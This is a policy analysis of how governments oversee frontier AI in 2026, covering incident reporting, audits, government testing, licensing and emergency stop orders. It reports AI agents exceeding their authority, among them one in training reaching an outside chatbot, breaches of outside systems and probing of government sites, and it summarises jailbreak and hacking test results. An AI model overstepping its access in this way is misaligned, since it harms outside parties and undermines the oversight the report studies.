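Other incidents in 2026 also began before release or inside a company. In an OpenAI training run on September 20, for example, an agent reached an outside chatbot. The misconfigured evaluations behind Anthropic's three breaches dated back to April, but the company disclosed them only on July 30, according to the Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

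A rule that exempts all events in testing would therefore exclude much of the public evidence about agents that exceed their authority. It would also treat similar events differently. The September 20 agent was in training rather than testing, so the Kill Switch Act's exclusion might not cover it, while an agent that did the same thing in an evaluation would be exempt.

Testers provoke bad behavior every day, and if they had to report all of it, they would overwhelm the regulator and have a reason to test more gently. This is a sensible reason for an exclusion, but it is much weaker once a model has affected a system outside the test. Somebody who never agreed to take part in the experiment has then been exposed to it, and what the developer was trying to measure matters very little to them. An exclusion limited to behavior that stays inside the test environment would exempt routine cases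 but still require a report in the Hugging Face case.

Some lawmakers wanted to go beyond reporting. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A containment duty would apply before a model escapes, whereas an incident report can only help afterward.

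### What companies have filed

Companies have had to report incidents to the EU since August 2025 and to California since January 2026, but no public figures show how many reports they have filed. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports, but it doesn't give a count of submissions. An August 2026 version of the office's *Reports to the Legislature* list included nothing on SB 53.

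Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' disclosures are exempt from California's public records act. The first anonymized report on incidents is due from January 1, 2027, when the attorney general must also begin publishing a similar report on employees' disclosures. If OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face breach, the state has no duty to tell anyone outside government. The European Commission has no duty to publish incident reports either, and it has released no known figures.

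Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system can help the next attacker. But outsiders can't tell whether companies have had few reportable incidents, have interpreted the definitions narrowly, or have ignored them. A yearly total from California would help a little. A total of zero for 2026 would be the most informative, since it would show that the state's definition didn't cover any of the incidents described here.

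According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats in Congress have indicated that once they take control in January, they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee with subpoena power could learn more about the first year of SB 53 than the statute will make public.

### Confidentiality and immunity in aviation

Aviation has also had to learn from people who have reasons to keep quiet. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of approach instruction. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

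Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report errors and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it, and it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the person files within 10 days. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Accidents must be reported through a separate channel. The system has received more than two million reports.

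The AI Incident Reporting Act would adopt part of this arrangement. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. They could still act to prevent a danger to public safety, punish a failure to report, and establish liability from evidence they found independently. SB 53 provides confidentiality but no comparable immunity, and the state's attorney general and emergency office may still share reports with other agencies.

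Moran's version is in one way more generous than aviation's, because it protects reports of deliberate or reckless decisions as fully as reports of honest mistakes. The ban on using reports to regulate is also awkward, because reporting is partly meant to show regulators which rules need changing. If a report showed that a company's containment was hopeless, an official could presumably respond to the immediate danger, but it is unclear whether she could then impose stricter requirements on that company. Moran's version would be closer to aviation's if the immunity covered only inadvertent failures and blocked only penalties, not new rules.

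The comparison with aviation is also limited by the small number of frontier AI companies. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects her because hundreds of thousands of people fly, guide or repair aircraft. Perhaps five companies would be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so readers would know which one was behind a report that "a developer" lost control of about 1,200 agents in July. Anonymity would therefore do little to reassure a company worried about its reputation. It could protect individual researchers better, which is a reason to model employee disclosures on the aviation system as well. A better model for companies would be another FAA program, under which airlines that promptly disclose and fix their own violations usually avoid a fine.

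### Whether reporting discourages looking

Immunity is meant to answer the objection that a duty to report discourages companies from looking for incidents, since a company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents to report. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader form of this criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He warns that mandates can create "a sort of false baseline of safety," where companies only meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. He was discussing shutdown requirements, but the concern also applies to reporting, because a company could build its monitoring around the events listed in the statute and neglect others.

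Whether a company saves money by not looking for incidents depends on how likely they are to surface anyway. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $5 million in legal work and lost business, and an incident it never notices has a one-in-ten chance of surfacing later at a cost of $100 million. Not looking then costs $10 million on average, so looking is cheaper. If the chance is only one in 50, not looking costs $2 million on average, and a company that cares only about money will not check its logs.

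The chance of exposure was high in the Hugging Face case because the victim noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI had identified the source. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare access for at least six weeks. Protecting employees who report makes exposure more likely, since a company can't count on silence from everyone who has seen the logs. Immunity reduces what a company stands to lose by reporting. The objection therefore supports designing the duty carefully, but it is a weak argument against having one, because without a duty a company would be just as free to ignore its logs and also free to hide what it found.

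A law can also require companies to look for incidents. The European Code asks signatories to have methods for finding serious incidents, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a large developer's framework to explain how it identifies them. These requirements are useful but loose, and American health privacy rules go further. They treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day that any member of its workforce knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. This makes clear whose knowledge counts and removes the advantage of not checking for breaches.

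None of the AI texts with a fixed deadline has a clause like this. Under all of them, OpenAI's reporting period for the Medicare files could have started in August at the earliest, and it would never have started if nobody at the company had looked.

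## Outside checks by auditors and government testers

A company will have few incidents to report if it never reads its own logs, and companies that write their own safety frameworks can also judge whether they have followed them. Lawmakers have therefore proposed several kinds of outside checks. People call nearly all of them "audits," although the outsiders may be doing quite different jobs that require different access.

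### What an outsider can check

Suppose a developer's framework promises that contractors will spend 200 hours trying to jailbreak each new model before release. A compliance auditor reads the contracts and timesheets to check whether they did the work. A reviewer of the framework's adequacy asks whether 200 hours is enough, and what the company would have done if the contractors had succeeded. A tester tries to jailbreak the model herself.

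| Check | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its framework promises? | Internal records, logs and staff; little or no use of the model |
| Adequacy review | If the company keeps its promises, is the remaining risk acceptable? | The same, plus unredacted risk assessments, raw test results, security arrangements and plans for unreleased models |
| Direct testing | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The model itself, preferably before release, with safeguards on and off, and enough time |

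A company can pass one check and fail another. The contractors may have worked all 200 hours but tried only old attacks, in which case the company kept a promise that was too weak. Or a tester may fail to jailbreak a model whose weights are stored on a poorly protected server, a weakness that prompting would not reveal.

In direct testing, the kind of access often determines the result. Ordinary customers can only type prompts and read answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious testers also need to inspect a model's internal workings, fine-tune it and read how its developer built it. Testers can learn much more about what a thief could do with a model's weights by testing a version without refusals than by testing one that refuses every dangerous request.

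### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private bodies to judge AI companies comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and again in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are accountable to no one.

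Under their scheme, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every company must buy regulation from one of these regulators but may choose which, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government monitors the results and withdraws the license of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

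Competition on its own would favor the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes. Officials can do this for self-driving cars by counting crashes. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes," but for catastrophic AI risk there have been almost no incidents to count so far.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office published, would require an annual compliance audit of every large developer. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no license. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records and could interview staff, though the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on site without taking notes. The signed report would explain any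 material departure from the framework and assess whether the executives responsible for it have real authority.

Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill is unclear about whether officials would see more than the public. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce only the redacted report, even on request, but a general clause on redactions requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. Congress should resolve this conflict before passing the bill.

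Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for the adequacy review. To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would prescribe corrections, how it would keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to approve the plan and find the IVO independent of the AI industry, and could consult expert panels on particular risks.

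The IVO could ask for access to any unredacted materials, records, staff or systems that it reasonably needed, including those about models the developer used only internally. The developer could impose security rules, but they would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If those rules materially limited what the IVO saw, the IVO would have to describe the limitation in its report. Access to "systems" would probably let an IVO test a model itself. The plan in its license and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would determine whether it had to do so.

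An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to soften them first. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The 72 hours would start only when the IVO made that determination, so it could keep studying a suspected danger without triggering the deadline.

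The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from it, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete or failed in its other duties. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified fell short of the bill's risk benchmark, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception encourages IVOs to record every weakness they find, but also to pad their lists of recommendations to protect themselves. An official who receives 80 recommendations may struggle to tell which ones matter.

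Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." This criticism is fair because an IVO might report in January and again in July that a company's safeguards are inadequate, without either report justifying an emergency order.

The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If a law passed in January 2027 and the first license followed three months after the rules, developers would have until about October 2028 to hire one. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to hire an IVO.

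### Illinois, California and Europe

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring annual outside audits in SB 315. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, and the enacted law does not require developers to hire any outside assessor.

California has since turned to the supply of auditors, with SB 813's verification organizations and AB 1405's registry. This sequence makes some sense, because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. The preemption clause in FRONTIER's July text covers outside audits and verification, so it would interfere with both states' approaches.

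The EU's Code of Practice focuses on direct testing. A signatory's own staff and qualified, independent outsiders must both evaluate its most capable models. The signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

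The second exception is realistic, but it lets the company decide who is qualified. A company that offers poor access or low pay may attract few good evaluators. The Commission can question the company's search for evaluators, and its response to the first such case will probably determine whether the exception stays narrow.

### The White House Accord and its December deadline

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models in training and deployment, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. An independent external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees both the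 team and the auditor.

The government announced no means of enforcing the commitments, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump used the phrase "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." The original text also set no firm deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

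Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Another of its leaders, Scott Kupor, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance. He said officials would not just wait for companies to report that they had done the work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

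The deadline for hiring auditors is a published promise by the six companies, not an order from the Force. It comes from a White House statement issued on December 3, after members of the Force met with the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies promised that by the end of December they would each have an internal team in place and an outside auditor to check the safety of their models. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the same day.

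These dates leave 28 days to find an auditor, who may then start work a month before minimum standards exist. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*, the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The industry will thus help write the standards, hire the auditors and receive their findings. As described, the auditor's task is closest to a compliance audit, since it covers whether controls operate properly and leaves the companies to decide which controls to have. The published terms do not require auditors to report their findings to the public or the government.

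The Accord gives six boards a reason to ask for evidence they might not otherwise have requested. It could also prepare the companies and their auditors for a binding law. Crowell & Moring note, however, that the Accord states only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time."

### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right to examine models, so it relies on voluntary agreements, which grew out of commitments companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Developers often let it test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. The institute does not certify models as safe and has no power to stop a release.

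With this access, the institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The institute then tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the testers estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

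Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate. With three successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded bank. But a single complete success was enough to show that the model could carry out such an attack, which no review of Anthropic's paperwork would have shown.

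Tests of safeguards can show how hard they are to bypass, which a company's statement that a model has safeguards does not. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested, but that the effort required had risen sharply. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to find one in an earlier model and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

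In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. The administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has published only a few of them.

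These agreements are voluntary, as is the federal review that Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. It covers "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not say whether they would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A company that was not invited to the briefing would have had to decide whether to take part without being able to read about the process.

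CAISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. For its September 2025 evaluation, it downloaded the weights of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on its own servers, and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although government testers work for politicians with interests of their own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, for example, used the announcement to promote American AI over Chinese.

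The European Commission has the strongest legal position. The AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code.

Where access is voluntary, the company also controls the timing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days for safety evaluations, compared with months for earlier models. Testers may worry that complaining too much will reduce their access to the next model. Government testers don't need a developer's money, but in Britain and the United States they depend on its willingness to give them access.

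### Auditors who please the client

The main objection to private audits is that the auditor wants to be hired again. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning tens of millions of dollars a year from the company, and before 2008 the rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. Defenders of auditing reply that an audit firm's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. A field experiment in India tested whether concern for reputation is enough to keep auditors honest.

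In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

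- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose its own;
- a central fund paid every auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched those repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came mostly from the incentives rather than from better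 auditors.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. That is a modest change for an average plant, but the experiment did not change the pollution limits. The researchers introduced most of the changes to the system together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

AI lawmakers have adopted little of this package.

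| Gujarat's change | Nearest equivalent in the AI rules |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None; developers choose their own auditors and verifiers |
| Flat fee from a central fund | FRONTIER bars fees that depend on a compliance audit's results, but the developer still negotiates the fee and pays it |
| Random repeat checks | No routine program; the European Commission can evaluate a model itself |
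| Pay for accuracy | None; under FRONTIER, an IVO can lose its license for poor work |

FRONTIER bans fees tied to results, but an auditor can have a reason to be lenient without them. In Gujarat, an auditor who reported high readings at a plant could expect to lose the client. FRONTIER has no comparable rule to stop a developer from replacing a strict compliance auditor the next year. For IVOs, the Under Secretary has to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could try to use them to limit switching or pool the fees. The sponsors call the rulemaking power narrow, so a developer would probably challenge such rules in court.

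The threat of losing a license is a weaker deterrent in a small market, where each verifier has few clients. If a verifier has two clients, each worth $10 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 50 percent chance of losing one of them, honesty costs it $5 million on average. A false report that officials detect costs it its license and both clients, or $20 million. On money alone, honesty pays only if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. That threshold would be 5 percent with ten clients and 50 percent with one. Only about five developers would need an IVO under the July text, so most verifiers would have one or two clients each, unless a single firm took most of the market.

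Repeat checks would be the easiest of Gujarat's remedies to copy, at least for some of the work. An official can reread a sample of the logs behind a compliance audit, and a government institute can rerun a sample of a private tester's evaluations. An adequacy review can't be checked by repeating it, as a chimney reading can, because two careful experts can disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. Bias would therefore be hardest to prove in these reviews, which are the IVO's central task. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but it would examine the market as a whole rather than recheck individual verdicts.

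Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its own program in 2015. An AI version would need a levy on developers and a list of approved verifiers, from which the government would assign one to each company for a fixed term. This would remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. Developers also have good reason to worry about handing their most valuable secrets to a firm they didn't choose. With only a few qualified firms, random assignment might make little difference.

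### Too few auditors, and the case for staying on site

Few organizations can do this work. Accounting firms know how to run an audit but have little experience with dangerous capabilities. Specialist nonprofits such as METR know the models but are small. Many people who understand both auditing and the models are employed by the developers, and an IVO that hired them would have to show that it was still independent of the industry. All six signatories of the Accord are also looking for an external auditor in the same weeks of December.

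The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes auditing, wants audits for all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026), from the same institute, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a limited audit over a set period, and the highest would require continuous verification strong enough to detect deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends that the industry start at the lowest level and that the most advanced developers aim for the second in the near term. This is a sensible way to begin while there are too few auditors, as long as nobody assumes that a limited audit provides the assurance of the highest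 level.

Periodic audits also have trouble keeping up with the models. An IVO that reports every six months could miss a model that a company trains, uses internally and replaces between visits. An evaluator working inside the company could watch a training run as it happens, ask an engineer about an odd result the same day and see which internal warnings managers ignored. The draft SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators into companies, where they could work this way.

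For decades, other regulators have stationed staff at the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and American bank supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. Staff who work alongside a company may start to see things its way. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that examiners were too deferential to the banks. The nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector may stay at one site, partly to prevent this.

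Rotating evaluators is harder when only a few people can do the job, and a frontier AI company would have good reason to hire an evaluator who had spent a year inside it. A government that embeds evaluators would need to pay them well enough to keep them, and would need to bar them temporarily from joining the companies they had monitored.

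## Licenses and the power to stop a model

An evaluator who works inside an AI company may conclude that a model is dangerous, but she can't make the company stop using it. That takes legal authority, which lawmakers can grant in two ways. They can require a license, so that a company has to wait for the government's approval, or they can create an emergency power, which lets the company go ahead until the government orders it to stop. The difference matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, because only the license requirement then keeps the model off the market.

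### Permission to deploy and permission to develop

Licensing was the strictest option that Anderljung and colleagues considered for securing compliance. A licensing authority checks compliance beforehand, while a supervisory authority punishes a company after it breaks the rules. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that governments already use licenses in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

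Their main version was a license to deploy. A developer would apply before releasing a frontier model widely, and would get and keep the license by showing that it met a set of safety standards. They compared this with drug approval, in which a company must test a medicine properly before selling it.

A deployment license does not address models that are stolen before release, models that a company uses heavily in-house, or models it never intends to sell because their value lies in the inventions they produce. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested a development license as a possible complement. It might require the developer to protect the model's weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

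Regulators less often require permission to develop or possess a product than to sell it, but the United States has at least two precedents for doing so. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration even to test it, and must fly under restrictions, such as carrying no paying passengers and generally keeping away from crowded areas. The Federal Select Agent Program covers dangerous germs and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Most people who possess, use or transfer them must register, follow handling rules, pass a security check and accept inspections. Because these duties apply from possession, even if no sale is planned, the program is the closer precedent for regulating a company that holds the weights of a dangerous model.

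The 2023 paper reserved licenses for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. It did not recommend licensing the models of its day. It also warned that governments should first invest in standards, tests and expert staff, since officials who know less than the companies they license may end up serving those companies' interests. Small developers might need subsidies to meet the requirements.

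By that test, the case for licensing in late 2026 is stronger than it was but still incomplete. There is much better evidence of possible large-scale harm, but the standards and staff needed for licensing are still mostly missing. It is also too early to call the other kinds of regulation inadequate, because the American transparency laws are less than a year old and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August.

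OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate that May. Lawmakers then settled on published safety frameworks, which were much easier to pass. New licensing proposals reached Congress in 2026, and some go well beyond those of 2023.

### The powers compared

The table covers the main American proposals and the powers the EU and China already have. A dash means the bill's published summary doesn't cover the point.

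| Instrument | Who decides, and when | Finding or condition | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator, before release | Approval, with evaluations by private verifiers | Until approval | — |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), before release or after a substantial modification | Developer generally has to carry out the agency's recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | — |
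| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, before release | Developer must take part in testing; no pass mark | Until the developer complies | — |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), provisional order | Secretary of Commerce, at any stage | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Commerce Department hearing; no court except on constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), final order | Same | Full written finding of the same risk | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Federal court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
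| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department, after an incident | Covered incident; consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | — | A judge decides before any halt |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, once the model is on the market | Restriction, withdrawal or recall is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | EU courts |
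| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration, before a public launch | Security assessment and accepted filing | Until acceptance | Ordinary administrative review |

Only MONITOR is a license in the full sense of the 2023 paper. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing a condition of deployment, Biometric Update reported when the senators unveiled it. But a developer that took part could still release a model that did badly in testing. Officials would learn about the danger but couldn't stop the model unless Congress later gave them that power.

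Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would set a deadline for government reviews of AI models, in which the NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but if the agency were short of staff, models could be released without a finished review.

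The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a license to develop. It would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and it would let CAISI, the federal testing center, require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities or on the resources that go into them. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read these clauses as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

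Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed licensing AI companies themselves. Under her National AI Charter Act, Congress would decide whether a company valued at $1 billion or more could operate, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would still need federal approval before release. The framework isn't yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company."

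### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act sets out the power to stop a model in more detail than any other American text. In the July version, which Trahan's office published, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. An order could cover only certain customers, uses or channels, or apply only while specified safeguards were absent. It would have to describe the danger, set a timeline and state the conditions for ending the order.

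The process starts with a provisional order. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip these steps if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The weak point is that the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, judges the Secretary's own order.

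A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis. The finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, and the assessment must apply those methods. The court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order.

An order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and later models that a company subject to the order trained largely on the model's outputs. Otherwise a company could comply by withdrawing one model and then release a near-copy. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not bind someone unconnected to them who had downloaded the weights before the order and was running them alone.

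The bill needs a more precise definition of imminent danger. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition requires the chance to be present, but the disaster could be years away. The Secretary could then use emergency orders against almost any model with a serious unresolved risk. A court would probably give "imminent" its everyday meaning, but Congress could remove the doubt by specifying a time period.

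Anthropic's draft bill uses much the same thresholds for harm. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and a federal judge in Washington would have to order it, according to Baker Botts. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Senate negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

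American judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, even before the other side has had a chance to respond, which eases the usual worry that going to court is too slow. Such an order generally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. Congress could let the Secretary act alone for a few days and then require a judge's approval. The Secretary could then respond to a real emergency, and a company would not have to wait as long as 45 days before it could turn to a court.

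Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department could order a company to slow or stop its systems only after a covered incident, and the company would have to keep the ability to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That requirement matters as much as the power to give the order, because a company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may be unable to cut off a model quickly without taking down its customers' systems, or may have lost track of some of the copies.

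### Europe's recall power and China's filing rule

The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but under Article 93 of the AI Act it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer binding commitments. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, but the decisions stay in force unless the court suspends them.

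China's rules come closer to a license. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The filing is formally a registration, but in practice the company waits for acceptance before it opens the service to everyone. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration examines the application, and the national office reviews it. Baidu was in the first group of companies accepted and opened its chatbot to the public at the end of August 2023.

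Under a technical standard from February 2024, applicants needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample, refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The standard's list of risks began with content that violates "core socialist values," and most of the rest concerned discrimination, commercial misconduct, privacy and unreliable answers. A model might therefore do well even if it could plan a cyberattack, as long as it answered political questions carefully. A national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

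Chinese authorities had accepted 302 AI services by the end of 2024. This shows that a government can review hundreds of services before launch without preventing its companies from competing. It is much weaker evidence that a license can prevent a catastrophe, because the filing mostly tests other things and does not cover research models and internal tools that never reach the public.

### What the US executive branch does now

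No American law requires a company to get federal approval before it releases a model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

Under the voluntary review that Trump ordered on June 2, a developer can let officials test a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to MeriTalk, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The framework is still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what officials look for or what they do when they find it.

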